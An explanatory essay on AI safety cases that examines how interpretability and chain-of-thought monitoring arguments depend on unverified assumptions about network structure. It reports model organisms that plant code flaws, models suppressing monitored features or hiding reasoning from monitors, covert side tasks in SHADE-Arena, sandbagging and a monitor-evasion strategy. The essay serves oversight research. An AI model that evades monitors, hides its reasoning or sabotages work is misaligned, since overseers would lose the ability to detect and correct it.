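# Safety arguments that rest on unverified assumptions about the structure of neural networks

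## Safety cases and the assumptions behind them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator of a nuclear plant writes one to justify running the plant, and a regulator decides whether it is good enough. Since 2024, some AI developers have made safety cases part of their policies for their most capable models.

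These models are neural networks, very large computations whose details are learned from data rather than designed. Some arguments for their safety rely on what researchers find inside the network, and these may hold only if the network is organised in a particular way, for instance if it stores each concept in one identifiable place. If the network is organised differently, the argument can fail even when every measurement in it is correct.

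### What a safety case contains

*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false. The document gives the example that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive fission products, both in normal operation and in the faults that engineers anticipate. Evidence might include calculations, test results and operating records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Claims support other claims, up to a single top claim that the system is acceptably safe.

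Most safety cases also contain statements that they don't support with evidence. Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams of boxes and arrows in Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) uses an oval marked "A" for assumptions, and defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In its example, a team argues that a system is safe because all hazards have been eliminated, and assumes that it has identified all the credible ones. If the team missed one, the system may still be dangerous even if every hazard on the list has been eliminated. An assumption attached to one step applies to the whole argument beneath that step, so a large part of a safety case can depend on a single assumption.

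Safety cases developed in Britain, largely in response to accidents. A 1957 fire in a plutonium production reactor at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate (*UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, Nuclear Engineering International). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in the nuclear industry to 1965. A standard condition of British nuclear site licences now requires the operator to produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. Barrell (1992), who ran the government's offshore safety division, described the safety case regulations the division was preparing in response. The automotive industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted the method.

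A bad safety case can be worse than none, because people stop looking for hazards. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. A year or two earlier, the aircraft's manufacturers had delivered a safety case in which they declared it safe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, said that the manufacturers had failed to close off or properly mitigate 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. He also listed faults he had found in military safety cases generally, including "prior assumptions of safety", where writers argued that a platform was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

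One remedy is to look for what safety engineers call defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in a safety case might be wrong. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. A defeater for this claim is that the drone may encounter unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. The paper lists incorrect assumptions as a common source of defeaters, along with incomplete evidence and unforeseen interactions between systems.

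*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim false, from undermining defeaters, which are reasons to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference, which means the conclusion does not follow from the evidence even if the evidence is sound. Mistakes about the internal structure of a neural network mostly lead to undercutting defeaters.

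*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety case, requires a comprehensive search for defeaters and an answer to each one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They treat a claim as unsupported, along with every claim above it, until the team has dealt with each defeater that affects it. The team can refute a defeater with evidence, or accept it and change the system or the argument.

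### The move into frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues trace the current interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Two international reports on AI safety have since drawn on these papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also took up the work. Its *Safety cases at AISI* sets out a 2024 plan to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. The institute said that anyone writing such a case at the time would have to make assumptions about the results of future experiments.

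The difficulty comes from how these systems are developed. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification and know how its components behave. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train a large AI model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do. No design document explains why the model behaves as it does. Feakins and colleagues complain that, as a result, many AI safety cases just report that nobody found a problem before release. In older industries, the safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system goes out of service.

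Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give this as one reason to study a model's internal workings, a field known as mechanistic interpretability. Other reasons are the hope of detecting intentions that a model does not reveal in its output, and of giving guarantees that hold beyond the test inputs.

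### What researchers look at inside a network

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (numbers set during training) and passes on a new list. This new list is the layer's activation for that input. In a language model, each word or word fragment has its own activation at every layer, often thousands of numbers long. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, which is why researchers speak of directions in activation space.

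The numbers are unlabeled. Researchers search them for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's processing, such as the text being in French or the model being about to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as the geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to such a property, and they require the structure to have a causal effect on what the model does.

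A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a feature from a network's activations. They collect inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, and record the activation *h* of each one at a chosen layer. Then they fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain the information in some form, but this doesn't show whether the network uses it.

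A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a tool that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

*h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …*

Here the *d*'s are the directions, and almost all the coefficients *z* are zero for any one input. The dictionary usually holds several times as many directions as the activation has entries. Standard training penalises the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, and the second penalty pushes most of the coefficients to zero. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a direction is most active and work out what it might stand for.

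Researchers learn what a model's output depends on through interventions, which are deliberate changes to its activations or weights. If removing a certain direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing harmful requests, then its refusals depended on that direction, at least for the requests they tried. Researchers also test their methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known flaw, such as lying about one topic. They can then check whether a method finds the flaw, which they can't do with an ordinary commercial model because nobody knows in advance what flaws it has.

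### What counts as a structural assumption

A safety argument makes a structural assumption when it relies on a claim about how a network represents or computes things but hasn't shown that the claim is true of that network. Structural assumptions are easy to confuse with other things that a safety case takes for granted.

Suppose a company wants an AI coding assistant to work on its servers and writes a safety case for it. The company may assume that its tests resemble deployment, so that the assistant will behave on real tasks as it did in testing. This is an assumption about behaviour, and the company can check it by comparing the tests with records of real use, without examining the network's internals. The company may also assume that users cannot access the weights and so cannot train the safeguards away. This is an assumption about the setting, and a security audit can test it. The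 safety case could fail if either assumption were false, but neither is about how the network works inside.

A finding about this particular network is also not an assumption. If removing a direction from the assistant's own activations stopped the refusals, the safety case can use that result, but its authors must be careful about how far it applies. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only way the model represents refusal. Other structures, in other layers or of another shape, may also contribute. Going from "this direction affects refusal" to "all refusal depends on this direction" therefore adds a structural assumption. So does applying the result to a retrained version of the assistant without repeating the experiment, because retraining changes the weights.

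Four structural assumptions matter most for arguments about AI safety. Linear representation is the assumption that a network stores a feature as a direction in activation space, so researchers can read it out with a weighted sum of activations. Modularity is the assumption that the network divides into parts with different functions, which engineers can change or remove separately. Universality is the assumption that the same features or algorithms recur in separately trained networks, so researchers could study one and draw conclusions about another. Completeness is the assumption that researchers' explanation covers everything in the network that matters for the behaviour in question.

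Each of the four assumptions has some basis. Barez and colleagues list linear representation and universality among the core hypotheses of their field. They describe these hypotheses as "not yet rigorously proven" and conclude that each holds in some settings and fails in others. They also say that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete.

### The removal test

A safety case can include a structural assumption that matters little to it. An assumption is load-bearing if removing it would change the safety conclusion. A reviewer can test this by deleting the assumption wherever the case relies on it, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the rest still supports the top claim. Deleting an assumption means no longer taking it for granted, which is different from supposing it false. Weakening the conclusion also counts as changing it, for instance from "safe to run unattended"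 to "safe if a person approves every action".

The test should remove an assumption wherever it appears in the safety case, because seemingly separate lines of support can share it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation advises that a key safety claim usually needs several lines of support with different types of evidence. A probe and a sparse autoencoder may look like two such lines, but if both arguments rely on the feature being a linear direction, removing that assumption undermines both. Two assumptions may also back each other up, so that the case survives the loss of either one but not of both. The test then has to include removing them together.

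Suppose the top claim about the coding assistant is that it can safely work unattended because it will not secretly sabotage the company's code. The evidence comes from a probe that researchers trained on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour. The probe told the two apart in tests and has raised no alarm during a month of trial use. The conclusion that the assistant has not been deceiving anyone depends on the assumption that its deception always shows up along the direction the probe reads. Without that assumption, the test results and the lack of alarms are still accurate, but they no longer support the top claim, because the probe would also have raised no alarm if the assistant's deception took some other form. The assumption is therefore load-bearing, and the possibility that the assistant represents some kinds of deception differently is an undercutting defeater.

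Now suppose the concern is that the assistant will leak customer records. While examining the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, researchers notice that a direction they associate with account numbers is also active on encoded text. They therefore try asking for records in code, and the assistant hands them over. Engineers respond by cutting off its access to the customer database, and auditors confirm that it has no way left to read the records or any copy of them. The researchers might never have tried encoded requests if they had not expected concepts to appear as directions, but that assumption only guided their search for evidence. The top claim, that the assistant cannot leak these records, holds without the assumption because it rests on what the assistant can access and not on how it represents account numbers.

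The safety case would depend on the assumption if the engineers had left the access in place and only trained the assistant to refuse encoded requests, and if the case had also relied on a search of the whole dictionary that found no other way to extract records. An empty search is reassuring only if every route to a leak would appear as a direction in the dictionary.

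## How an assumption about a network's structure carries a safety argument

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two safety arguments that depend on how a neural network works internally. The first, a 2024 sketch of how the company might argue for the safety of models that did not yet exist, relies on researchers finding dangerous intentions in a model's activations. The second, from an April 2026 risk report on a model that Anthropic's staff were already using, relies on the model having to write down any long chain of reasoning. At certain steps, both arguments rely on an assumption about the network's structure instead of evidence.

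### Monitoring for dangerous features

Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote the 2024 sketch as one of three, each describing a possible component of a safety case for models at "AI Safety Level 4". None of Anthropic's models had then reached this level on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. A model at this level might be good enough at strategy to sabotage its developer's work while appearing cooperative, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was safe. Grosse wrote that the sketches were not company policy and that none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

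The interpretability sketch comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers apply dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to the model's activations and obtain a large set of features. This assumes linear representation, because each feature in the dictionary is a direction.
2. They pick out the "features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. This assumes completeness, because every harmful plan has to involve at least one feature on their list.
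3. A monitor watches these features while the model is in use. If they are active more than a handful of times, Anthropic withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. This assumes transfer: a feature that researchers found under test conditions must also be active when the model misbehaves in earnest.
4. The model cannot keep the features inactive while it carries out a harmful plan.
5. The features stay inactive, so the model has not been acting on harmful plans.

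Engineers could certainly build such a monitor, but a lack of alerts might not show that the network is safe. If the monitor missed one harmful plan in ten at random, it would miss five separate plans in a row only once in 100,000 times, so a long period without alerts would be strong evidence against harmful planning. If the dictionary instead has no entry for the kind of intention behind these plans, the monitor would miss all five, and a year without alerts would be no stronger evidence than a day without them.

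A set of features extracted from a model could realistically be missing some. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, they described the resulting set as incomplete. They also said they had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

### Finding features that are almost never active

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern. By definition they are almost never active in normal use, since a few activations are enough to make the company withdraw the model. Dictionary learning generally finds only features that occur in its training data. Researchers would therefore have to learn these features from other data and hope that they transfer.

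Goldowsky-Dill considered four ways researchers might get examples of harmful behaviour. They could use a version of the model from before its safety training and hope that the same directions keep their meaning afterwards. They could feed the model transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not produce itself. They could tell the model to behave badly, but this cannot be enough on its own, because a safe model should refuse to do something catastrophic even when instructed. Finally, they could alter the activations to push the model towards bad behaviour, although Goldowsky-Dill was unsure how features learned from an altered model would apply to the unaltered one.

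The problem is easier for features that are dangerous only in some contexts. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and researchers could learn a feature for deception from such examples. They could then check whether the feature is also active when a model vouches for code it has secretly backdoored. Goldowsky-Dill thought such tests could make it seem likely that the feature transfers, but that it would be hard to get high confidence from them. The tests would need realistic model organisms, and it is hard to make a convincing one of a scheming AI.

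Grosse agreed that finding these features was an open problem and might not be solvable. Grosse added that there might also be no single feature that indicates bad intent clearly enough. The monitor could then check for circuits (groups of connected features that carry out part of a computation) or for combinations of features. For example, it could raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active but no feature attributing the thoughts to a fictional character is.

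Combining features reduces the dependence on any one of them, but it does not solve the transfer problem. A combination may even be more fragile, because more features have to keep their meaning in deployment. In Grosse's example, a model that treated its real sabotage as role-play would activate the fiction feature and so suppress the alarm.

### Whether a model could hide from the monitor

The premise that a model cannot suppress its own features is different because it concerns what the network can do to itself. A model might learn to suppress them if its training rewarded it for not triggering the monitor, so the sketch includes a precaution against training on the monitor's measurements. Grosse wrote that suppressing features without such feedback, on the first attempt, would take capabilities "well beyond what we consider plausible". A note next to this claim acknowledges that a real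 safety case would have to justify it, and that Anthropic did not clearly know what that justification would look like.

One reader of the sketch suggested asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as inactive as possible, an experiment that researchers could run immediately. If larger models did better at this, the premise would be getting weaker.

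The sketch also includes a trial of the whole method, in which a red team trains a model organism to misbehave in one specific context and tries to get it past the monitor. If the monitor caught it, that would be good evidence that the method works against the kinds of flaws people know how to train into a model. Whether it would also be evidence about flaws that arise on their own again depends on transfer.

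Earlier in 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues compared interpretability with other ways of arguing that an AI system is safe in *Safety Cases*. They rated sixteen arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could provide at best, and how well they would hold up for very powerful systems. Two of the arguments use interpretability, one to show that a model's reasoning is constrained and the other to show that the model is trustworthy. They ranked three other arguments highest: monitoring, testbeds (trials on comparable systems), and "externalized reasoning", in which a model does its difficult thinking in text that people can read. None of the sixteen got full marks on every scale.

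### Reasoning that has to be written down

Anthropic's 2026 argument belongs to the externalized reasoning family and starts from how a language model produces text. The model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. For each token, it runs its activations through all its layers once, which researchers call a forward pass. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, so a network with *L* layers can perform at most about *L* sequential steps in a single pass. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but this doesn't raise the limit on sequential steps.

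A model can lengthen the chain of steps by writing text. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, and the next pass can build on it. Over *T* tokens of reasoning, a model with *L* layers can take as many as *T × L* steps in sequence. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, that would be 100,000 steps instead of 100. The intermediate results have to go through the text, known as the model's chain of thought, where a person or another model can read them.

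The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has stated the general assumption that standard architectures such as the transformer, the design behind most language models, cannot reason at length without a chain of thought. It said other designs might be able to, and advised developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning, all else being equal, until interpretability offers as much insight.

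*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives another reason to expect a reasoning model's written reasoning to be revealing. Developers usually reward the model for its final answer and do not grade the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applies the idea to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used widely for its own coding and research and released to only a few customers. Anthropic considered six ways in which the model might do serious harm, among them planting backdoors in code, undermining safety research and copying its own weights out of the company. It thought the model might be able to do everything these required, given enough computation, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. It therefore did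 not claim that the model was too weak to cause harm. It claimed that the model would struggle to do so in secret, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. When written reasoning helps the model, it helps through content that people can read, and the text carries no hidden code.
2. If a topic is missing from the text, any reasoning about it must therefore take place within forward passes.
3. Within a forward pass, the model can do only limited sequential reasoning. This is the structural assumption.
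4. The model is therefore much worse at performing a complex task covertly than openly, at least when the task benefits from step-by-step reasoning.

Anthropic distinguished this from the stronger claim that written reasoning accurately explains why a model acts. It had "little confidence" in the stronger claim for any frontier model, because studies had found many cases where models left out unflattering information. A model may well act on something it never mentions. The narrower claim is only that its written reasoning doesn't help it think about that thing.

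Anthropic knows how many layers its model has, which partly establishes the limit on steps per pass. But it has to assume that sabotage requires more reasoning than the model can do within that limit. The layer count can't confirm this assumption, because one network may do far more than another in the same number of steps.

### Anthropic's evidence and its gaps

To test for hidden codes in a model's reasoning, Anthropic researchers paraphrased its reasoning on mathematics problems and had it continue from the paraphrase. The scores did not drop, as they would have if the model had been storing information it needed in its choice of words. This is good evidence for mathematics, the only subject tested, but a paraphrase would preserve any signal in the choice or order of ideas.

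Anthropic also compared the model's performance with and without written reasoning. It measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to solve the problems that the model solves half the time. The horizon for mathematics was much longer when the model could write out its reasoning, and the model's results in software engineering improved as it used more computation on each task. These comparisons show that writing helps, but they don't establish an upper limit on what the model can do without it, especially in tasks that Anthropic didn't test.

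One finding seemed to point the other way. Mythos Preview did slightly better when Anthropic filled the space for reasoning with a meaningless sequence such as "1 2 3". The model was apparently using the extra forward passes for computation unrelated to the text. Anthropic argued that this computation must be almost entirely parallel, because the filler tokens carry no intermediate results from one pass to the next. If the account of forward passes is right, we should expect this, because the extra passes add parallel computation but no sequential steps.

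Anthropic listed several weaknesses in its own argument. A technical error gave the code that scored the model during reinforcement learning (training by reward) access to the written reasoning in about 8% of episodes. Anthropic did not know whether this had taught the model to make its reasoning look good. Early in training, the model had also learned from transcripts of older Claude models, some of whose predecessors had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic had not broadly surveyed which dangerous tasks the model could do without extended reasoning. Some forms of harm, such as subtle sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could, may also need little reasoning of any kind.

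Further tests checked whether the model could keep a secret while working. In one of these, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When the model wrote long chains of thought, it succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. That rate is low, but the tests may understate the danger because the researchers had to put the secret instructions in the prompt. A model might more easily conceal a goal that it had acquired in training and never seen written down.

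Even a model that has to write its plans down can escape detection. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain of five conditions that monitoring of written reasoning depends on, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. The monitor may fail to do so because, for example, it is too weak or it is a model that colludes with the one it watches. Anthropic's argument about forward passes addresses neither possibility.

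### How the assumption weakened during 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In May, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked well but warned that their foundations were likely to erode.

The institute's tests of unreleased models later in the year confirmed the warning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

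A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's results. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

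In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write, treating both as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training also reasoned better without writing, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues called monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

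Developers cannot easily avoid this problem, because better text prediction is the main aim of initial training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link and calls on all leading developers to publish their own figures.

Changes in architecture affect the argument more directly. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that can run its activations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. If it loops *k* times, the longest chain of steps between two tokens grows from *L* to *k × L*, and none of the added steps appear in the text. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had already said Astra reasons less in visible text.

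Anthropic made its claim only about Mythos Preview, so results from other companies' later models do not refute it. But those results do mean that a developer cannot reuse the argument for a new model without repeating the tests. Anthropic reported that the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5, its next model in the line, was somewhat denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret. This is a separate problem, because a monitor depends on understanding the text as well as on the model having to write it.

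### What Anthropic's risk reports rest on

White-box evidence, which researchers get by examining or altering a model's internals, had a modest place in Anthropic's risk reports for 2026. In the February report, Anthropic included "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of several kinds of evidence about the model's alignment. One of the report's main claims was that the model had a limited ability to reason without writing.

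In April, Anthropic argued that its earlier models had probably not been hiding dangerous goals, because they were too poor at concealment to have done so for long without giving some sign. It added that a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models offered further reassurance. The argument does not depend on this white-box evidence.

Another part of the April report depends more on white-box evidence. Models can often recognise a test and may behave better when they do, so Anthropic relied mainly on records of its own staff using the model for real work. Everyday work seldom includes extreme or hostile situations, so the company had to rely on artificial tests for those. To check these tests, researchers inhibited the directions in the model's activations that they associated with awareness of being tested, then ran the tests again. The model became modestly more likely to go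 along with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

That result is reassuring only if the model's awareness of testing lies mainly along the directions that the researchers found. Otherwise, its behaviour could have stayed the same because it still recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose hidden misalignment, and it had not used the method in its most realistic tests. Without this check, records of real use would still support the claim that recognition of tests posed little risk, but the support would be weaker for extreme cases.

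More of the safety argument depends on the assumption about forward passes than on either of these, although the evidence for it comes almost entirely from behaviour. Anthropic's risk estimate has two parts: whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. A model that could reason at length without writing might work out unobserved that it was in a test, which would undermine the first part. It might also plan sabotage without leaving a plan for monitors to read, which would undermine the second. The argument that earlier models had no hidden goals also depends on the assumption, because it relies on those models being poor at concealment.

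Some of Anthropic's other evidence does not depend on this assumption. The company's monitors also check the model's actions, and on SHADE-Arena they flagged 97% of attempts at the side task when the model used extended reasoning and 94% when it did not. But these are averages over attacks that did not exploit the monitors' worst weaknesses. A tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a strategy that the monitors almost never caught. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit such weaknesses unless someone described them to it.

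Behavioural tests before release also have gaps. Anthropic trained a model organism that put flaws into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The pre-release audit missed this behaviour, but the monitoring system detected it.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), so the change was based on its models' behavior. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Writing more of that code gives a model more chances to plant a backdoor, one of the harms the April report considered.

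## Stating and testing a structural assumption

Anthropic limited its claim about forward passes to one named model, so a later model clearly needs its own tests. Researchers often state structural assumptions much more loosely. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Much of the work they reviewed assumes the hypothesis in order to justify a method, such as a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder.

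### Claims that could turn out to be false

The hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that networks represent all their features as directions. One counterexample refutes this, and researchers have found several, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is that networks represent some of their features as directions. One example is enough to make this true, and no number of counterexamples can refute it. The weak version is therefore no use in a safety case, which depends on whether the model the company wants to deploy represents deception as a direction.

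Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether the hypothesis is true without specifying the model, the location in it, the feature and the inputs. Each of these can change the answer. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white discs were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. GloVe, an older system that represents words as lists of numbers, solved 75% of one set of word analogies by adding and subtracting those lists, but under 30% of a larger set. Location matters because the main theoretical results apply only to a network's last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. A safety case therefore cannot use those results to support a middle-layer probe.

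Their formal definition includes all four, along with a tolerance for error. Take a model *M*, a location *l* in it and a distribution *D* of inputs. Let *h(x)* be the activation at *l* for an input *x*, and let *y(x)* be the correct label, for instance 1 if a text is deceptive and 0 if it is honest. A loss function *ℓ* measures how wrong a prediction is, and *ε* is the largest average loss that the researchers will accept. The model represents the feature linearly at *l*, over *D*, if there are weights *W* and a constant *b* such that

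*E[ ℓ( W·h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε*

where *E* is the average over inputs from *D*. In words, some weighted sum of the activations predicts the label, and its average error on the stated inputs stays within the stated tolerance. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is one minus the accuracy, so an *ε* of 0.05 requires a probe that is right at least 95% of the time.

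This part of the definition covers only the formation of a representation, meaning that the information is present in linear form. A probe alone cannot establish that the model uses the representation. To test this, researchers specify an intervention *I* and replace the activation *h(x)* with *I(h(x))*. The model uses the representation, over *D*, if its output then changes as it would if the feature itself had changed. For example, if *I* moves the activation along a supposed direction for French, the model should start writing in French.

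Formation and use matter to different safety arguments. Removing a direction to stop a behaviour works only if the model uses that direction. A monitor needs only formation, as long as the claim covers the inputs the model will meet in deployment. Developers can seldom test on those inputs in advance, but evidence of use gives them some reason to expect the probe to keep working. If the model's deception has to pass through the direction, the probe should detect it in new situations too, whereas a direction that merely accompanied deception in the training examples may not be active elsewhere.

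Anyone who uses this definition in a safety case has to choose *D* and *ℓ* carefully. If one in 10,000 of a coding assistant's reports is deceptive, a probe that always outputs "honest" is right 99.99% of the time and would satisfy almost any tolerance. The safety case should therefore give both the share of deceptive reports that the probe misses and the share of honest reports that it flags. The definition also requires only that suitable *W* and *b* exist. A monitor uses values that engineers fitted beforehand, so the safety case needs the stronger claim that those values work on deployed inputs without refitting.

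### The same form for modularity and universality

Lee and colleagues wrote their definition for linear representation only. The versions below, for modularity and universality, are the present author's extension of it.

A modularity claim should name the model *M*, the part *S* that engineers would remove, the function *f* that they want to remove with it, and a list of functions that they want to keep. Let *s(M, f)* be the model's score on a stated test of *f*, and let *s₀* be the score of a comparable model that never learned *f*. The claim holds if

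*s(M − S, f) ≤ s₀ + ε*, and *s(M, g) − s(M − S, g) ≤ δ* for every function *g* on the list.

The claim is that the model without *S* is hardly better at *f* than a model that never learned it, and hardly worse at anything else that matters. If *f* is a dangerous capability and outsiders can obtain the weights, the claim should also include a limit on how much retraining the testers may do before they measure the score. The distinction between formation and use applies here too. Observing that *S* is active whenever the model performs *f* is like fitting a probe, in that it doesn't show whether the model can perform *f* without *S*. Testers can only learn that by removing *S*.

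A universality claim involves two models. Suppose that researchers have fitted a probe, with values *W* and *b*, on a model *M₁* and want to rely on it in *M₂*. They need a map *A* that translates activations of *M₂* into those of *M₁*, and they should fit this map on ordinary text, without labelled examples of the feature. Writing *h₂(x)* for the activation in *M₂*, the claim is that

*E[ ℓ( W·A(h₂(x)) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε*

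with *W* and *b* exactly as they were in *M₁*. If the researchers refit the probe on labelled examples from *M₂*, they are testing whether *M₂* represents the feature linearly. That may be worth knowing, but it says nothing about whether they could have relied on the findings from *M₁*.

### A checkable entry

Suppose that the makers of the coding assistant want it to work unattended, and that their safety case contains the sentence "deception is linearly represented". A version that somebody could check might look like this, with invented details:

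| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Assistant 3.1, with the exact weights now in production |
| Location | Output of layer 40, averaged over the tokens of each report to the user |
| Feature | The assistant reports that a check passed, after reading a log that shows it failed |
| Inputs | Reports from unattended sessions on the company's own code |
| Claim | Formation only: probe version 7, without refitting, tells these reports from honest ones |
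| Threshold | No misses in 60 independent deceptive reports, and alarms on at most 1% of honest reports |
| Owner | The head of monitoring, who must withdraw the claim if a test fails |
| Expiry | Any change to the weights, or six months, whichever comes first |

The entry is much narrower than the sentence it replaces. It covers false reports about checks but not, for instance, a subtle flaw that the assistant plants in the code and never mentions. A reviewer can easily see that the entry does not support a top claim about sabotage in general. That gap was hard to see in the original sentence because it used the word "deception".

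The expiry condition is there because the object of study keeps changing. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where researchers can keep gathering evidence about the same universe.

Few published safety cases are this specific. Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments. Arguments that a system is "no worse than" some baseline often lacked a numerical threshold. Many of the safety cases lacked information on how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was, and at most 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring after deployment.

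### What a fair test needs

A score means little without a baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored the directions the autoencoders learned with a common automated method, in which a language model reads texts that activate a direction and writes an explanation of what the direction stands for. A model then uses the explanation to judge whether the words marked in a passage are the ones on which the direction is active. In many settings, directions from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

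A random network has learned nothing, so a good score on this measure cannot show that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text itself, and that a random network preserves much of it. Another of their measures did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the later layers of trained networks, directions responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they mostly responded to only one word or a few. This is a reason to base a safety case on a measure that random networks score poorly on.

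In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and trained autoencoders in which some components stayed at or close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did as well in a test of causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), in which researchers change a direction to alter one fact in the model's output without altering others. An intervention therefore needs a baseline, as a probe does. The comparison is not entirely clean, because in one design those components could still move some way from their starting values and so learn a little.

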